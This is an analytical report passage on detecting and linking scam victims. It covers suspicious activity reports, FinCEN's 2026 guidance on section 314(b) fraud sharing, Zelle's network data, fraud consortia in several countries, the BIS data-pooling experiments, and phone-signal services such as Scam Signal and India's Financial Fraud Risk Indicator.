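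A search for that term would mostly find reports of criminals showing banks fake identities. The alert describes people who open accounts with AI-generated driver's licenses and passport photos. Eight of its nine warning signs concern a customer's identity or how the customer proves it, such as a photo that doesn't fit the date of birth or an excuse to avoid a live video check. The ninth is a new account with rapid or risky transactions. Only a short passage mentions scammers who use a fake voice to pose as a relative or an executive, and none of the warning signs would help a bank recognize such a call.

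The term could still help to catch a voice-clone gang through the accounts that receive its money. FinCEN found that criminals had used accounts opened with fake identities to receive and launder money from other frauds, including authorized payment scams. If the mule account in Case B has an AI-generated face on its paperwork, the receiving bank might report it under this term without learning about the parent's phone call.

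The list of terms that FinCEN (2026) updated in July 2026 has entries for fuel smuggling, student aid fraud and human trafficking during the World Cup, but no separate term for voice cloning. A bank that reports Case A would have to combine the terms for deepfakes and elder exploitation. Case C would fit the term for email compromise. An investigator who searched for reports with both the deepfake and elder exploitation terms would find some voice-clone scams, mixed with cases where someone used a fake license to get into an older person's account.

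A new term would be easy to add, but counting the reports that use it would give only the number of suspected cases. The victim's bank didn't hear the call and knows only what the customer remembers, and the listening tests described earlier suggest that customers often can't tell a clone from the real person. The family's best evidence is that the grandson was at work during the call, which shows that someone imitated him but not whether they used software. A bank can have better evidence if the victim kept a voicemail, or if the scammer phoned the bank itself in a customer's cloned voice. The bank may have recorded that call and can run a detector on the recording.

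A bank would do better to record what the customer heard than to decide whether AI was involved. An investigator can use a description like "The caller sounded exactly like her grandson and used his nickname" whether the voice came from a computer or a person imitating him.

### Can SARs link victims?

The SAR database combines names, account numbers and payments from institutions across the country, which no bank or carrier has on its own. In Case B, the parent's bank would name the mule account in its report. Another victim's bank would name the same account, and the receiving bank might report its owner. An investigator who searched for the account number would find all three reports. The $5,000 threshold matters less for the receiving bank, because a mule account that takes in eight payments of $2,000 exceeds it, even though none of the victims' banks would have to file.

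Once investigators have the name of someone they suspect of money laundering or terrorism, FinCEN can ask financial institutions across the country to check whether they hold accounts for that person. In the 2025 fiscal year, these requests covered 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject.

Case A leaves much less to search for, because the courier took cash and the only account in the report is the victim's. The details that repeat, such as the callback number and the supposed lawyer's name, would appear only in the free text, if at all. One bank may write the number with dashes and another without, or leave it out because the form has no obvious place for it. Current language models could extract these details from millions of reports and put them in a common format. This seems to me the most promising improvement available, but the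 models can't recover a number that the teller never asked for.

The number of SARs is another obstacle. Institutions filed 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Reading each one for five minutes would take around 140 people working eight hours a day. Automation may increase the number further. One specialist told Thomson Reuters that AI agents guarantee more SARs and "not necessarily better" ones. Raising the reporting threshold might reduce the number less than expected. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that doubling it would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018. A threshold of $10,000 would also have excused the bank in Case A from reporting.

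Suspicious activity reports can also come too late. The mule account in the earlier timing example took in eight payments in seven hours, and a bank that files on day 30 can't help any of those victims. Its report might help later victims if the gang keeps operating. If a gang would otherwise defraud ten people a month for two years, and the first reports lead to arrests after six months, up to 180 people escape. The Dominican call centers had more than 400 victims, so even a slow method could have helped there.

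The fraud manager at a Utah credit union told FBI investigators about a suspicious activity report on one of several people who were free while awaiting trial in an earlier case. That person seemed to be committing fraud again. Further reports and interviews led the FBI to a telemarketing scam that the main suspect and several others had set up in the meantime (FinCEN). Its callers persuaded mostly elderly people to pay $1,000 to $3,000 for a website that would supposedly earn them money.

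Each of those payments was below $5,000, so the victims' own banks might never have had to report them. The reports worked because they focused on a suspect instead of the victims, and because the fraud manager contacted the investigators directly. Since someone at the credit union already knew who would want to read the filing, the case is weaker evidence for the database than it first seems.

Investigators can also find a network without such a tip. In a drug case in Washington State, they identified a money courier while watching a trafficking group. Bank reports then showed that he had made large deposits in round amounts at many institutions around the country, and the investigators began examining the money-laundering organization behind him (FinCEN). Couriers in grandparent scams who deposit cash might leave a similar trail.

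FinCEN chose both cases to show the value of SARs, so they prove that the reports can expose a ring but not that they usually do. FinCEN clarified in June 2026 that banks wanting to warn each other sooner can share the underlying facts directly under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act (Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*).

### How often investigators use the reports

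FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of the data in the 2025 fiscal year. Of these, 2.52 million went through its own search tool, which 464 agencies can use. The rest came from federal agencies that have the data in their own systems. The total doesn't show how often SARs are read, because one search may return a thousand reports or none, and the searches also cover cash reports and other filings.

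Agencies also publish the share of their cases that are linked to a report. The main subject appeared in a SAR in nearly 80% of criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service, according to the IRS (2026). At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime had links to SARs or cash reports. These figures may reflect how many people appear in the database more than what the reports contributed, because a suspect who has moved a lot of money through banks is likely to be in it.

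A better measure is the share of investigations that begin with a report. At the IRS, 11.7% began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both SARs and cash reports, and FinCEN says 89.3% of those began with a SAR. That means about one investigation in ten started from a SAR. This is a respectable share, but these investigations concern tax and money laundering crimes, and a defrauded grandparent would report the scam to a different agency.

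FinCEN's survey of its users had much more favorable results. About 1,400 people responded, and 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the survey measures whether investigators value the data, not whether it is effective. I find that objection hard to answer, because people who get free access to information seldom say they don't want it.

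The banks' responses are bleaker. In the 2017 survey, banks that kept track said a median of 4% of their SARs led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. That figure is old, and it understates use because investigators can get what they need from a report without contacting the bank. There seems to be no good figure for how many SARs investigators open. The often-quoted finding that agencies accessed only about 5.4% of reports over ten years comes from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) and concerns cash reports, not SARs. GAO also notes there that FinCEN doesn't track what agencies do with the data they download.

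Because of such gaps, banks rarely learn which of their reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't record how useful the reports were, so FinCEN has little to pass on. Without feedback, a fraud department can't learn, for example, that investigators needed the callback number but not two pages of account history. The IRS started a program in March 2025 to give banks more feedback. It also takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to read reports and hand out leads. These teams are probably the most likely to notice a local grandparent scam.

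### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In its October 2025 answers, FinCEN mainly told banks what they don't have to do. They don't have to review a customer again every 90 days after filing a SAR, though many had believed for years that they did, and can rely on their normal monitoring instead. FinCEN had only ever suggested repeat reports. Under the old routine, a bank that learned of suspicious activity on day 0 would file on day 30, wait for a 90-day period to end on day 120, and file again by day 150. Banks also don't have to write down why they decided against filing.

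Dropping the reviews should free up staff, and little of value may be lost, since a second report on day 150 does not help someone who paid a mule account in the first week. The risk is that a bank drops the reviews without monitoring good enough to detect when a dormant mule account becomes active again.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of the programs that banks must run against money laundering. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report everything, and the changes would take effect 12 months after a final rule (JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*). FinCEN hadn't issued that rule by September 10, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advised banks on how to prepare for it. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal doesn't change SARs themselves or make investigators disclose more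 about how they use them. Those changes matter most for linking victims.

### Does mandatory reporting of elder abuse help?

A SAR goes to the Treasury, but most states also have laws that require people to report elder financial abuse to adult protective services or the police, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The argument for such a duty is that it takes the decision away from a branch manager who fears offending a customer, and gets the victim local help. But staff may report every odd withdrawal to protect themselves, which would make urgent cases harder to spot. Some customers may also say less to a teller who has to report what they hear.

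Counting reports can't show whether a duty to report protects people, because such a duty should produce more reports even if it protects nobody. A fall in reports doesn't mean that protection has weakened, either. In Carlin and colleagues' study of state laws, reports and recorded crimes against older people fell together.

That study is also the closest evidence on the question, though it concerns permission to act rather than a duty to report. It gives some reason to think that calling a relative before the money leaves does more good than filing a report afterwards. Researchers could test a reporting duty properly by applying the same method to older people's losses in states that introduced one, counting theft by relatives separately from scams by strangers.

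## Sharing fraud data between banks and payment companies

In Case B, suppose eight victims at different banks pay into the same mule account. Each victim's bank sees only one transfer, but the receiving bank and the payment network may see all eight.

Banks can fill some of these gaps by sharing fraud data with each other. A suspicious activity report may take a month to reach the Treasury, but a warning from one bank to another can arrive while victims are still sending money. A group of companies that pool or exchange such data is called a fraud data consortium.

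### Lists, requests and pooled models

The simplest design is a shared list of suspect accounts. When a victim reports a scam, their bank adds the receiving account to the list. Before other member banks send a payment, their software looks up the recipient's account and holds or questions the payment if the account is listed. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, but the list contains only accounts that someone has already reported.

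In a direct request, one bank contacts another about a particular customer or payment. The parent's bank tells the receiving bank about the complaint and asks it to freeze the money. The receiving bank checks the account, finds seven other senders and can alert their banks. The request can therefore protect customers of banks that don't share fraud data, as long as someone at the receiving bank reads it and acts quickly.

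A pooled model can work before anyone complains:

1. The operator combines data on payments into each account from all the member banks. A payment network already has much of this data.
2. It trains a model on accounts that banks have confirmed as fraudulent.
3. When the parent presses "send", their bank asks the operator about the recipient.
4. The operator returns a risk score, or facts such as the account's age and the number of strangers who have paid into it that day.
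5. The bank combines this with what it knows about the parent and decides whether to pay, hold or refuse.
6. Banks later report which payments were fraudulent, and the operator retrains the model.

The table applies the designs to the earlier timing example, where eight victims pay one hour apart, starting at hour 0, and the first complaint comes at hour 4. It assumes that banks can act on a complaint within half an hour and that the model flags the account after three payments.

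| Design | When banks can act | Payments they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shared list | Hour 4.5 | The last three, if those victims' banks check the list |
| Direct request | Hour 4.5 | The last three, whichever banks the victims use |
| Pooled model | Just after hour 2 | The last five, if those victims' banks use the model |

The pooled model is the fastest, but it relies on weaker evidence because no victim has complained yet.

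### Following money from bank to bank

Suppose four victims have paid a total of $20,000 into a mule account, and ten minutes later the gang sends the money to accounts at three other banks. An investigator who relies on direct requests has to contact all three, and each may find that the money has moved again. If a bank takes two hours to answer and the gang moves the money in ten minutes, the investigator falls further behind with each request. A payment network operator can follow all the transfers at once until the money leaves its network.

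Even when tracing is too slow to recover the money, it can reveal that many mule accounts send money to the same destination. Banks can then look for other accounts that pay into it.

### Section 314(b) and the 2026 guidance

A US bank that tells another bank about a customer may face a privacy lawsuit. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives financial institutions a safe harbor from civil liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. Taking part is voluntary. Both institutions must register with FinCEN and keep the information secure, as Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains. They must still keep suspicious activity reports secret.

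Banks have long hesitated to use Section 314(b) for fraud, partly because they were unsure of its scope, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued a fact sheet stating that the safe harbor covers suspected fraud. Banks can exchange transaction records, device identifiers, IP addresses and video footage, even while the activity is still going on. Sidley's *Beyond AML* adds that they can share alerts from their monitoring systems and decisions to close an account.

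The fact sheet also lets a bank share a suspicion of fraud without first identifying stolen money being laundered or having a reason to think the information concerns the other bank's customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. Either requirement could slow a warning. In Case B, the receiving bank could send every registered bank the identifier of the phone that managed the mule account, and those banks could check whether anyone had used the same phone to open accounts with them. After a scam like Case A, a bank could share footage of a runner depositing the cash.

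### Does the safe harbor really cover fraud?

The statute and its regulations mention only "possible terrorist activity or money laundering". But the legal definition of money laundering involves the proceeds of certain crimes, including wire fraud and bank fraud, so FinCEN concludes that information about suspected fraud is information about possible money laundering.

Daniel Stipano, a lawyer and former banking regulator, objects that the safe harbor covers money laundering rather than fraud itself. He told Pape that no court has tested it, so nobody knows whether judges would accept FinCEN's reading. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thinks the fact sheet gives banks enough clarity to share, though he accepts that guidance isn't binding the way a law is. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute wants Congress to put the protection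 into the statute.

This disagreement may matter less than it seems for mule accounts. Moving stolen money through someone else's account is a typical way of laundering it, so a bank that shares its suspicions about the account in Case B has a good argument even under the narrow reading. Its argument is weaker if it stopped the parent's payment before any money moved, because there are no proceeds to launder. Warnings about these stopped payments are some of the most useful. FinCEN's reading also covers attempts, but a cautious legal department may wait for a court or Congress to agree.

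The safe harbor is less useful in Case C. The clerk's bank may be able to warn the foreign bank, but section 314(b) protects the clerk's bank only if the foreign bank meets the US definition of a financial institution, and most banks abroad probably don't.

### How many institutions take part

FinCEN says more than 7,200 institutions were registered under section 314(b) in the 2025 fiscal year, about half as many as the 13,887 that receive FinCEN's compulsory requests to search for suspects' accounts. Registration has hardly grown since the end of 2020, when FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting* counted just over 7,000 participants, including 4,279 banks and credit unions and 486 money services businesses.

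Institutions can register without sharing anything. In the 2025 fiscal year, about 1,690 institutions mentioned section 314(b) in a suspicious activity report, fewer than a quarter of the number registered. About 65,480 reports mentioned it, or 1.4% of the total. That number of reports was nearly four times the 17,384 in 2020, so the institutions that use the provision seem to be using it much more. These counts don't include sharing that a bank didn't mention in a report, such as warnings that stopped a scam but didn't lead to a report.

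All these figures predate the 2026 guidance. On July 9, 2026, the Federal Reserve sent the guidance to the banks it supervises in *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026), and another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, sent a similar letter. Sidley suggests that examiners may start asking banks whether their sharing procedures are fast enough. This could encourage more banks to take part, although participation is still voluntary.

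### The network behind Zelle

Zelle is a US payment network run by Early Warning Services, a company owned by seven large banks. Customers send money to a phone number or email address, known as a token, that the recipient has linked to a bank account. Zelle combines network-wide data with a form of shared blocklist.

Early Warning Services (2025) told banking regulators in a letter that, before each transfer, it sends the customer's bank data about the recipient, such as how long ago they registered the token, how many people have recently sent money to it, and how much. Network rules require the bank to use this data when deciding whether to stop or delay a risky payment.

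If a customer later reports a scam, their bank has one business day to tell Early Warning. The recipient's bank then has five business days to investigate and respond. If there are independent reports about the same recipient and no bank has blocked the recipient's token, Early Warning blocks it. For most consumer accounts, it can also block the recipient's other tokens, including those at other banks.

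In Case B, the data sent before each transfer would be the most useful. By the fourth payment, the victim's bank could learn that three other people had just paid a token registered that week. The reporting deadlines are too slow to help anyone who pays into a mule account that the gang uses for seven hours, but blocking the account holder's other tokens could protect later victims.

Reports of fraud and scams on Zelle fell by nearly 50% from 2022 to 2023 while transactions grew by 28%, according to Chance, an Early Warning executive. Reports per transaction therefore fell by about 60%. New York's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against Early Warning that the company developed important safeguards in 2019 but didn't introduce them until 2023, after which reported losses fell by hundreds of millions of dollars (Payments Dive).

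The company and the attorney general agree that there was a decline, which is fairly good evidence that it was real because they have opposite interests. The company wants credit for the decline, while the attorney general wants to show that it could have come four years earlier. Their agreement doesn't show how much of the decline came from the shared data, because the company introduced several measures and rule changes.

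On July 20, 2026, a New York judge let most of the state attorney general's lawsuit against Zelle proceed. The attorney general says fraudsters stole over $1 billion from consumers, and Zelle plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the company had broken the law. If the attorney general eventually wins, payment networks will have a stronger reason to act on the signs of fraud they can see.

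### Consortia in other countries

Card networks have long scored card payments for fraud risk, using details such as the type of shop. Early Warning notes that wires and many other bank transfers carry fewer such details. In 2023 Mastercard introduced a score for British account transfers, based partly on its tracing of money through mule accounts. Mastercard estimated that banks would prevent almost £100 million in scam payments a year if they all did as well as TSB, one of the first users. Savings could be lower at banks that already had better detection.

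Australia's banks built a system for direct requests, the Fraud Reporting Exchange. When it opened in May 2023, 17 banks had joined or were joining. A bank uses it to report a scam payment to the receiving bank in near real time, and members have agreed on how quickly to respond. In a trial, banks resolved most scam cases in less than half the time they had previously needed, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Australian banks join new Fraud Reporting Exchange digital platform* (2023). The association doesn't give the times or say how much more money the banks recovered. Cutting a case from ten days to four, for example, would help bank staff but still leave the scammers time to empty the account.

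A separate Australian network, BioCatch Trust, gives the sending bank a risk profile of the receiving account before a payment leaves. Between July and September 2025, it analyzed more than 180 million payments and identified over A$60 million in suspected fraud attempts. BioCatch, which sells the system, says the network has a profile for over 70% of payments and detects over 70% of the scams among them (BrokersView's *Australian Banks Flag Over $60 Million in Suspected Fraud* (2025)).

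If scam payments are as likely as others to have a profile, the network detects about half of them (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). CFOtech Australia's *Australia's real-time network stops AUD $60m in fraud attempts* (2025) reports that the network intercepted more than 70% of these payments, but omits that this rate applies only to payments with a profile. Neither figure means much without the number of honest payments the network flagged.

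National loss figures don't show whether BioCatch Trust has reduced scam losses. Australians reported A$2.18 billion in scam losses in 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024 but 29.7% below the 2022 peak, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Losses rose in BioCatch Trust's first full year, but they might have risen further without it. The earlier fall coincided with many other measures against scams.

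Tibshraeny (2026) reports in *More than 5000 'mule' bank accounts identified in NZ* that New Zealand's Fraud Intelligence Exchange flagged more than 5,000 mule accounts in nine months. The exchange has helped recover $10 million for victims, according to the New Zealand Banking Association's *Money mule pockets cash after Banking Ombudsman unfreezes account* (2026). That is about $2,000 per account, which could be a large or small share of the stolen money, depending on how much passed through the accounts.

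Singapore's platform, COSMIC, opened in April 2024 with six major banks. Members can share information about a business customer that shows several warning signs of financial crime, such as the use of a shell company. COSMIC began with business customers, so it would not have helped with a personal mule account like the one in Case B. It might help in Case C if the gang's company had accounts at two Singapore banks and one of them was already suspicious.

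### Experiments with pooled data

The Bank for International Settlements has run two experiments, Project Hertha and Project Aurora, on whether sharing data improves detection. Both looked for money laundering in synthetic data, so they tested whether software can find mule accounts. They did not test whether it can recognize a scam victim's payment.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* reports much larger gains than Hertha. Its data covered six invented countries, 29 institutions and over 155,000 accounts, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Models that pooled data within each country found about 60% of the money launderers, and one that pooled data across borders found about 75%. The cross-border model found three times as many launderers as banks working alone and raised 80% fewer false alarms.

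However, the banks working alone used fixed rules, while the pooled designs used machine learning, so much of the improvement could have come from better software rather than from sharing. Hertha gives a better estimate of what sharing adds, because the banks and the payment system used the same kind of model. Sharing raised the number of criminal accounts found by only 12%, but the banks received just risk scores from the payment system and might have gained more from pooling their customer data.

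Aurora's comparison between pooled designs is more useful. Using machine learning in both cases, moving from national to cross-border pools raised the share of launderers found from 60% to 75%. The national models had no data on the foreign parts of a criminal network, which is the problem in Case C. Aurora also tested a design where banks trained a model together without exchanging any payment data. This design found slightly under 70% of launderers but often missed the links between them, so investigators would have found individual mules without seeing that they worked for the same gang.

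Hertha shows that it also matters how banks use shared scores. Detection was worse with the payment system's scores alone than with the banks' own models. Taking the higher of the two scores improved a combined measure of detection rate and precision by about 6%. Feeding the payment system's score into each bank's own model improved it by 12%, because the model could learn when the score was reliable (BIS Innovation Hub).

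When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of the flags were correct, but it found only about a fifth of the criminal accounts. It could find 51% of them by flagging more accounts, but then 73% of the flags were wrong. A network could therefore use the scores to block payments to the few riskiest accounts and ask banks to question payments to other flagged accounts.

In Hertha, sharing improved detection most for three patterns, including the "fan-in", where many accounts pay into one, as in Case B. The Aurora researchers recommend long trials with real data, run alongside banks' existing systems, to find out whether such gains hold for real gangs.

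### Gaps that gangs can use

Banks have an incentive to take shared data without contributing any. Reporting a mule account takes staff time and carries legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to other banks' customers. In the earlier example of five victims, the chance that no bank would hear about the account was less than 2%. But if only half of the banks pass reports on, the chance that no report reaches the shared list is about 19%. Zelle deals with this by making reporting compulsory. A voluntary consortium could cut off members that don't contribute, but those members' customers would then lose protection.

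Banks also describe the same fraud in different ways. One bank might record the payment in Case B as an impersonation scam, while another records a similar complaint about the same account as a dispute between the customer and the recipient. If the consortium blocks an account after two scam reports, the mule account stays open because only one report counts. A model trained on these records will also learn from mislabeled examples. Early Warning Services recommends building on the ScamClassifier, a shared set of categories, but banks would still have to apply it consistently.

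Smaller banks may lack the staff or technology to take part. Zelle says its operator gives members fraud-detection software at no extra cost, but that helps only banks on the network. A gang can open its mule accounts at a bank outside any consortium. Other banks could still list those accounts after victims complain, but they would get no data on the accounts' age, devices or owners.

Entries on a list become less useful with age. A gang may abandon an account within a day, while the entry can cause trouble for the account's owner for years. A Zelle token may be a phone number that the carrier later gives to someone else. A consortium could remove entries after a few months unless a bank renews them, but a patient gang could then reuse old accounts. Freezes can also end too early. In New Zealand, a mule took the cash after the Banking Ombudsman, who handles complaints against banks, unfroze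 the account.

The supply of new mule accounts is a harder problem. New Zealand's figures work out to about 18 newly flagged accounts a day in a country of five million people. Australia's four largest banks flagged or closed thousands in one year, according to iTnews' *Australia's Big 4 banks 'exit' thousands of suspected mule accounts*. A gang can also check whether an account is listed by sending it a small payment from a member bank, then use a different account if a warning appears.

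Sharing information about people and devices makes it harder for scammers to replace closed mule accounts. If a bank closes a mule's account, the mule can't simply open one at another bank that checks applications against shared records. Early Warning runs a database for this purpose, and its Certos unit pools data from 5,000 banks, merchants and other organizations, partly to detect accounts opened under invented identities (American Banker's *Early Warning Services adds identity security unit Certos*). These checks do little against a gang that keeps recruiting people with clean records, unless the gang manages their accounts from the same devices.

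A gang can also avoid mule accounts at banks by taking cash, as in Case A, or cryptocurrency. For example, a scammer can have victims open accounts in their own names at a well-known exchange, transfer money there, and then send the coins to the gang. Each victim's bank sees its customer paying a legitimate company. The exchange can link victims more easily because it can see when several customers send coins to the same address. But the exchange would need to belong to the same consortium as the bank, and know which of the bank's customers the gang was calling, to warn the bank before the next victim pays.

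## Joining phone data to payment data

The fraud data that banks share leaves out the phone call. In Case B, the carrier can see that the parent has been on an incoming call for 20 minutes, and the bank can see that the parent is about to pay someone new. People often take long calls and pay new recipients, so neither company has much reason for concern. Someone who does both at once is more likely to be following a caller's instructions. Requiring both signals removes most of the false alarms, as in the earlier example of a country with 10 million payments a day.

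When a customer makes a payment, their phone carrier can tell the bank what is happening on their line. Carriers, banks and police can also pool reports from earlier victims and flag the phone numbers that scammers use, so that banks can check payments against them.

| | Live call check | Flagged phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank asks | Is our customer on a suspicious call now? | Has anyone connected this number with fraud? |
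| Main example | Scam Signal, in Britain | Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, in India |
| Needs an earlier victim | No | Usually |
| How a gang can avoid it | Call through a messaging app | Use a new number for each victim |

A live call check doesn't link victims, but it can protect the first person a gang calls.

### How Scam Signal works

The GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, and UK Finance announced Scam Signal in November 2024. Operators and banks had compared network data with fraudulent transfers to find call patterns that tended to accompany them, according to GSMA's *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024). The bank's software queries the operator automatically. In Case B, this could happen as follows:

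1. The parent enters the payment, and the bank's fraud software notices a new recipient and a large amount.
2. The software sends a query about the parent's mobile number.
3. The parent's mobile operator looks up the activity on that number and replies. In the version described in Telefónica's *Scam Signal API*, the reply gives the direction, start time and length of the call, and whether it is still in progress.
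4. The bank combines the reply with what it knows about the payment, then decides whether to pay, ask a question or hold the money.

Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms group that co-owns the British operator Virgin Media O2, describes a reply that doesn't include the other person's number or anything they said.

The direction and length of the call matter because honest customers also make payments while on the phone. A customer who rings a plumber for his account details makes an outgoing call, whereas a scammer usually calls the victim. Telefónica says that fraud calls often last more than 25 minutes. But a cousin who phones for half an hour and asks for her share of a holiday rental would produce the same pattern as a scam. A sensible first response is to ask on the screen whether someone on the phone has told the customer to make the payment. If the bank wants to talk to the customer, it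 may have to hold the payment first, because the call is keeping the customer's phone busy.

Telefónica also says that over 70% of authorized payment scams happen while the victim is on a call. That is hard to believe for British scams as a whole, because 71% of cases in 2025 were purchase scams (UK Finance, 2026), and people who buy nonexistent goods online are seldom on the phone with the seller when they pay. Telefónica's figure may be right for scams in which the caller poses as a bank or the police.

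### What the companies report

GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) says the service covers 85% of British mobile users, through Vodafone, EE and Virgin Media O2. Three, the fourth large operator, took part in the launch, but the GSMA did not list it among the networks where the service was live in December 2025.

The service reaches fewer people than this, because the victim's bank must use it too. JT, a Jersey telecoms company that sells Scam Signal to banks, says in *Stopping fraud with Mobile Intelligence* that several UK banks have integrated it. If those banks held half of all customers, and their customers used the same mix of operators as everyone else, the service would cover about 43% of people (0.85 × 0.5).

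All the published results come from companies that run or sell the service, or from their trade body.

| Who reports it | Result |
|---|---|
| GSMA, on a three-month Vodafone pilot | Detection 30% better at one large bank |
| FICO, whose fraud software uses the signal, through the GSMA | Detection up to 40% better; three false alarms for every scam caught |
| JT | About 41% fewer "scams in progress"; 43% lower fraud losses |
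| Telefónica | 41% fewer completed scams; 44% lower losses; 55% fewer false alarms |

The JT figures come from *Catching scams while the call is still live*, an interview published by ACI Worldwide, a payment software company. JT and Telefónica seem to describe the same British results, but a fall in scams "in progress" is different from a fall in completed scams, because a bank can stop more scams even if scammers attempt as many as before.

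The detection figure is also ambiguous. If a bank used to catch 50 scams out of 100, an improvement of 40% could mean it now catches 70, or 90 if FICO means percentage points. "Up to" means that this was the best result among several uses. A bank can always detect more scams by flagging more payments, so the improvement is hard to judge without the number of false alarms before and after.

Three false alarms per scam means a quarter of the flags are right. This is believable, since it is close to the 30% in the earlier hypothetical example, where a bank combined a fraud model with a second signal. But a bank could reach the same ratio while missing most scams if it flagged only very large payments made during very long calls. FICO's software also applies the signal to card payments, so the ratio may not describe bank transfers alone.

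None of these claims comes with a published method. Telefónica shares its accuracy figures and benchmarks only through consultation with its experts. A bank could test the service by querying it for every risky payment but using the reply in only a random half of cases, then comparing losses and the number of legitimate payments delayed in each half.

### How much fraud starts with a call or text

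In Britain, scams that began on phone networks accounted for 33% of losses to authorized payment scams in the first half of 2026, or about £104 million of the £316 million total reported by Business Quarter. For all of 2025, UK Finance attributed 17% of cases and 28% of losses, or about £161 million, to these scams.

These shares include texts, which a live call check wouldn't detect unless a call followed. They exclude scams that began on a website and later moved to the phone, even though the check could help with those. UK Finance also couldn't identify the origin of scams that accounted for 24% of the 2025 losses.

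National figures don't show the large fall in losses that the companies report. In the first half of 2024, before the launch, telecommunications accounted for 35% of £213.7 million in losses, or about £75 million. Two years later the figure was almost £30 million higher. Scam Signal may still have worked well at the banks that use it, because losses elsewhere could have grown. The live check best fits scams in which criminals pose as a bank, the police or another organization. Losses to these scams fell by 12% in 2025, but they had already been falling, so Scam Signal may not be the reason.

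### India's graded phone numbers

India's Department of Telecommunications launched the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator on May 22, 2025. It grades suspicious phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk. The grades draw on citizens' reports to a government portal, complaints to the national cybercrime portal, and information from carriers and banks, according to Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026). Banks and payment apps can check a number in a fraction of a second as the customer pays.

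The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, directed banks to adopt the Fraud Risk Indicator in June 2025. The advisories call for responses such as warning the customer, delaying the payment or declining it, according to Governance Now's *How DoT’s Fraud Risk Indicator empowers stakeholders* (2025). The payment app PhonePe warns the customer or blocks the payment, depending on the phone number's risk grade. In late 2025, the Department of Telecommunications (DoT) was grading 4,000 to 5,000 numbers a day as high risk, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *How India’s Fraud Risk Indicator Strengthens Real-Time Scam Detection*.

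The indicator suits India because many people there pay through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment system in which a phone number can identify the recipient. If the mule in Case B receives money this way, the department can raise the grade of the mule's number after the first victim complains, and the next victim's app can block the payment even if that victim uses a different bank. As with a shared list of accounts, this helps only people who pay after the complaint reaches the system. A number can also get a grade before anyone complains if a carrier or bank notices something suspicious about it.

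One report may expose several numbers. India's Ministry of Communications says that 793,000 citizen reports led to the disconnection of 3.95 million mobile connections. That is about five per report, probably because investigators also found other numbers registered to the same people or false identities. If so, India is linking numbers much as banks link accounts that share a device. The total doesn't show how many of the disconnected numbers belonged to scammers.

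### What counts as a prevented loss

According to the official release, the indicator helped prevent ₹5,043.73 crore in suspected fraud losses between May 2025 and August 2026. A crore is ten million, so this is about 50 billion rupees, or roughly $570 million at late-2025 exchange rates. The running total was ₹139 crore in August 2025 and ₹660 crore after six months. The government attributes the growth to wider adoption by banks and payment platforms, so the rising total is not evidence that the grades have become more accurate.

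The ministry said in February 2026 that such totals count potential fraud, which financial institutions report preventing when they decline payments or alert customers. A payment can therefore be included because a bank intervened, even if no one established that it was a scam.

Suppose a carrier gives a shopkeeper a number that a scammer used before him. A customer tries to pay him ₹2,000, the app declines the payment, and the customer pays in cash. The bank could report ₹2,000 in prevented fraud. If the customer tried three times, the bank might report ₹6,000, unless it removes repeated attempts. The total could also include money that a real victim later sent to the scammers through another account. The government has published no separate count of honest payments that banks declined, so outsiders can't subtract them from the total.

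The early figures are a reason for caution. GASA reports that the indicator stopped 4.8 million fraudulent transactions worth ₹140 crore in its first four months, an average of about ₹290, or just over $3, each. Few of them can have resembled the official release's example of a pensioner who kept their life savings. Some scams take tiny sums, and scammers may send small payments to test an account. An average this low would also result if many of the blocked payments were everyday purchases from people whose phone numbers had the wrong grade.

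The government could find out fairly cheaply by contacting a random sample of customers a week after a declined payment and asking what it was for. By then, most victims would probably know they had been dealing with a scammer, and customers whose payments were legitimate would know whether they had paid the bill another way.

### South Korea's shared platform

South Korea has put banks, carriers and police on one platform, called ASAP. When it opened in October 2025, it connected about 130 financial companies, which had often exchanged warnings by phone and fax (Financial Services Commission's *AI-based Anti-phishing Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP) Launched to Bolster Protection* (2025)). New rules opened it to carriers and investigators on August 4, 2026. Members can now submit phone numbers, account numbers and transaction histories without the consent of the people concerned (Financial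 Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026)).

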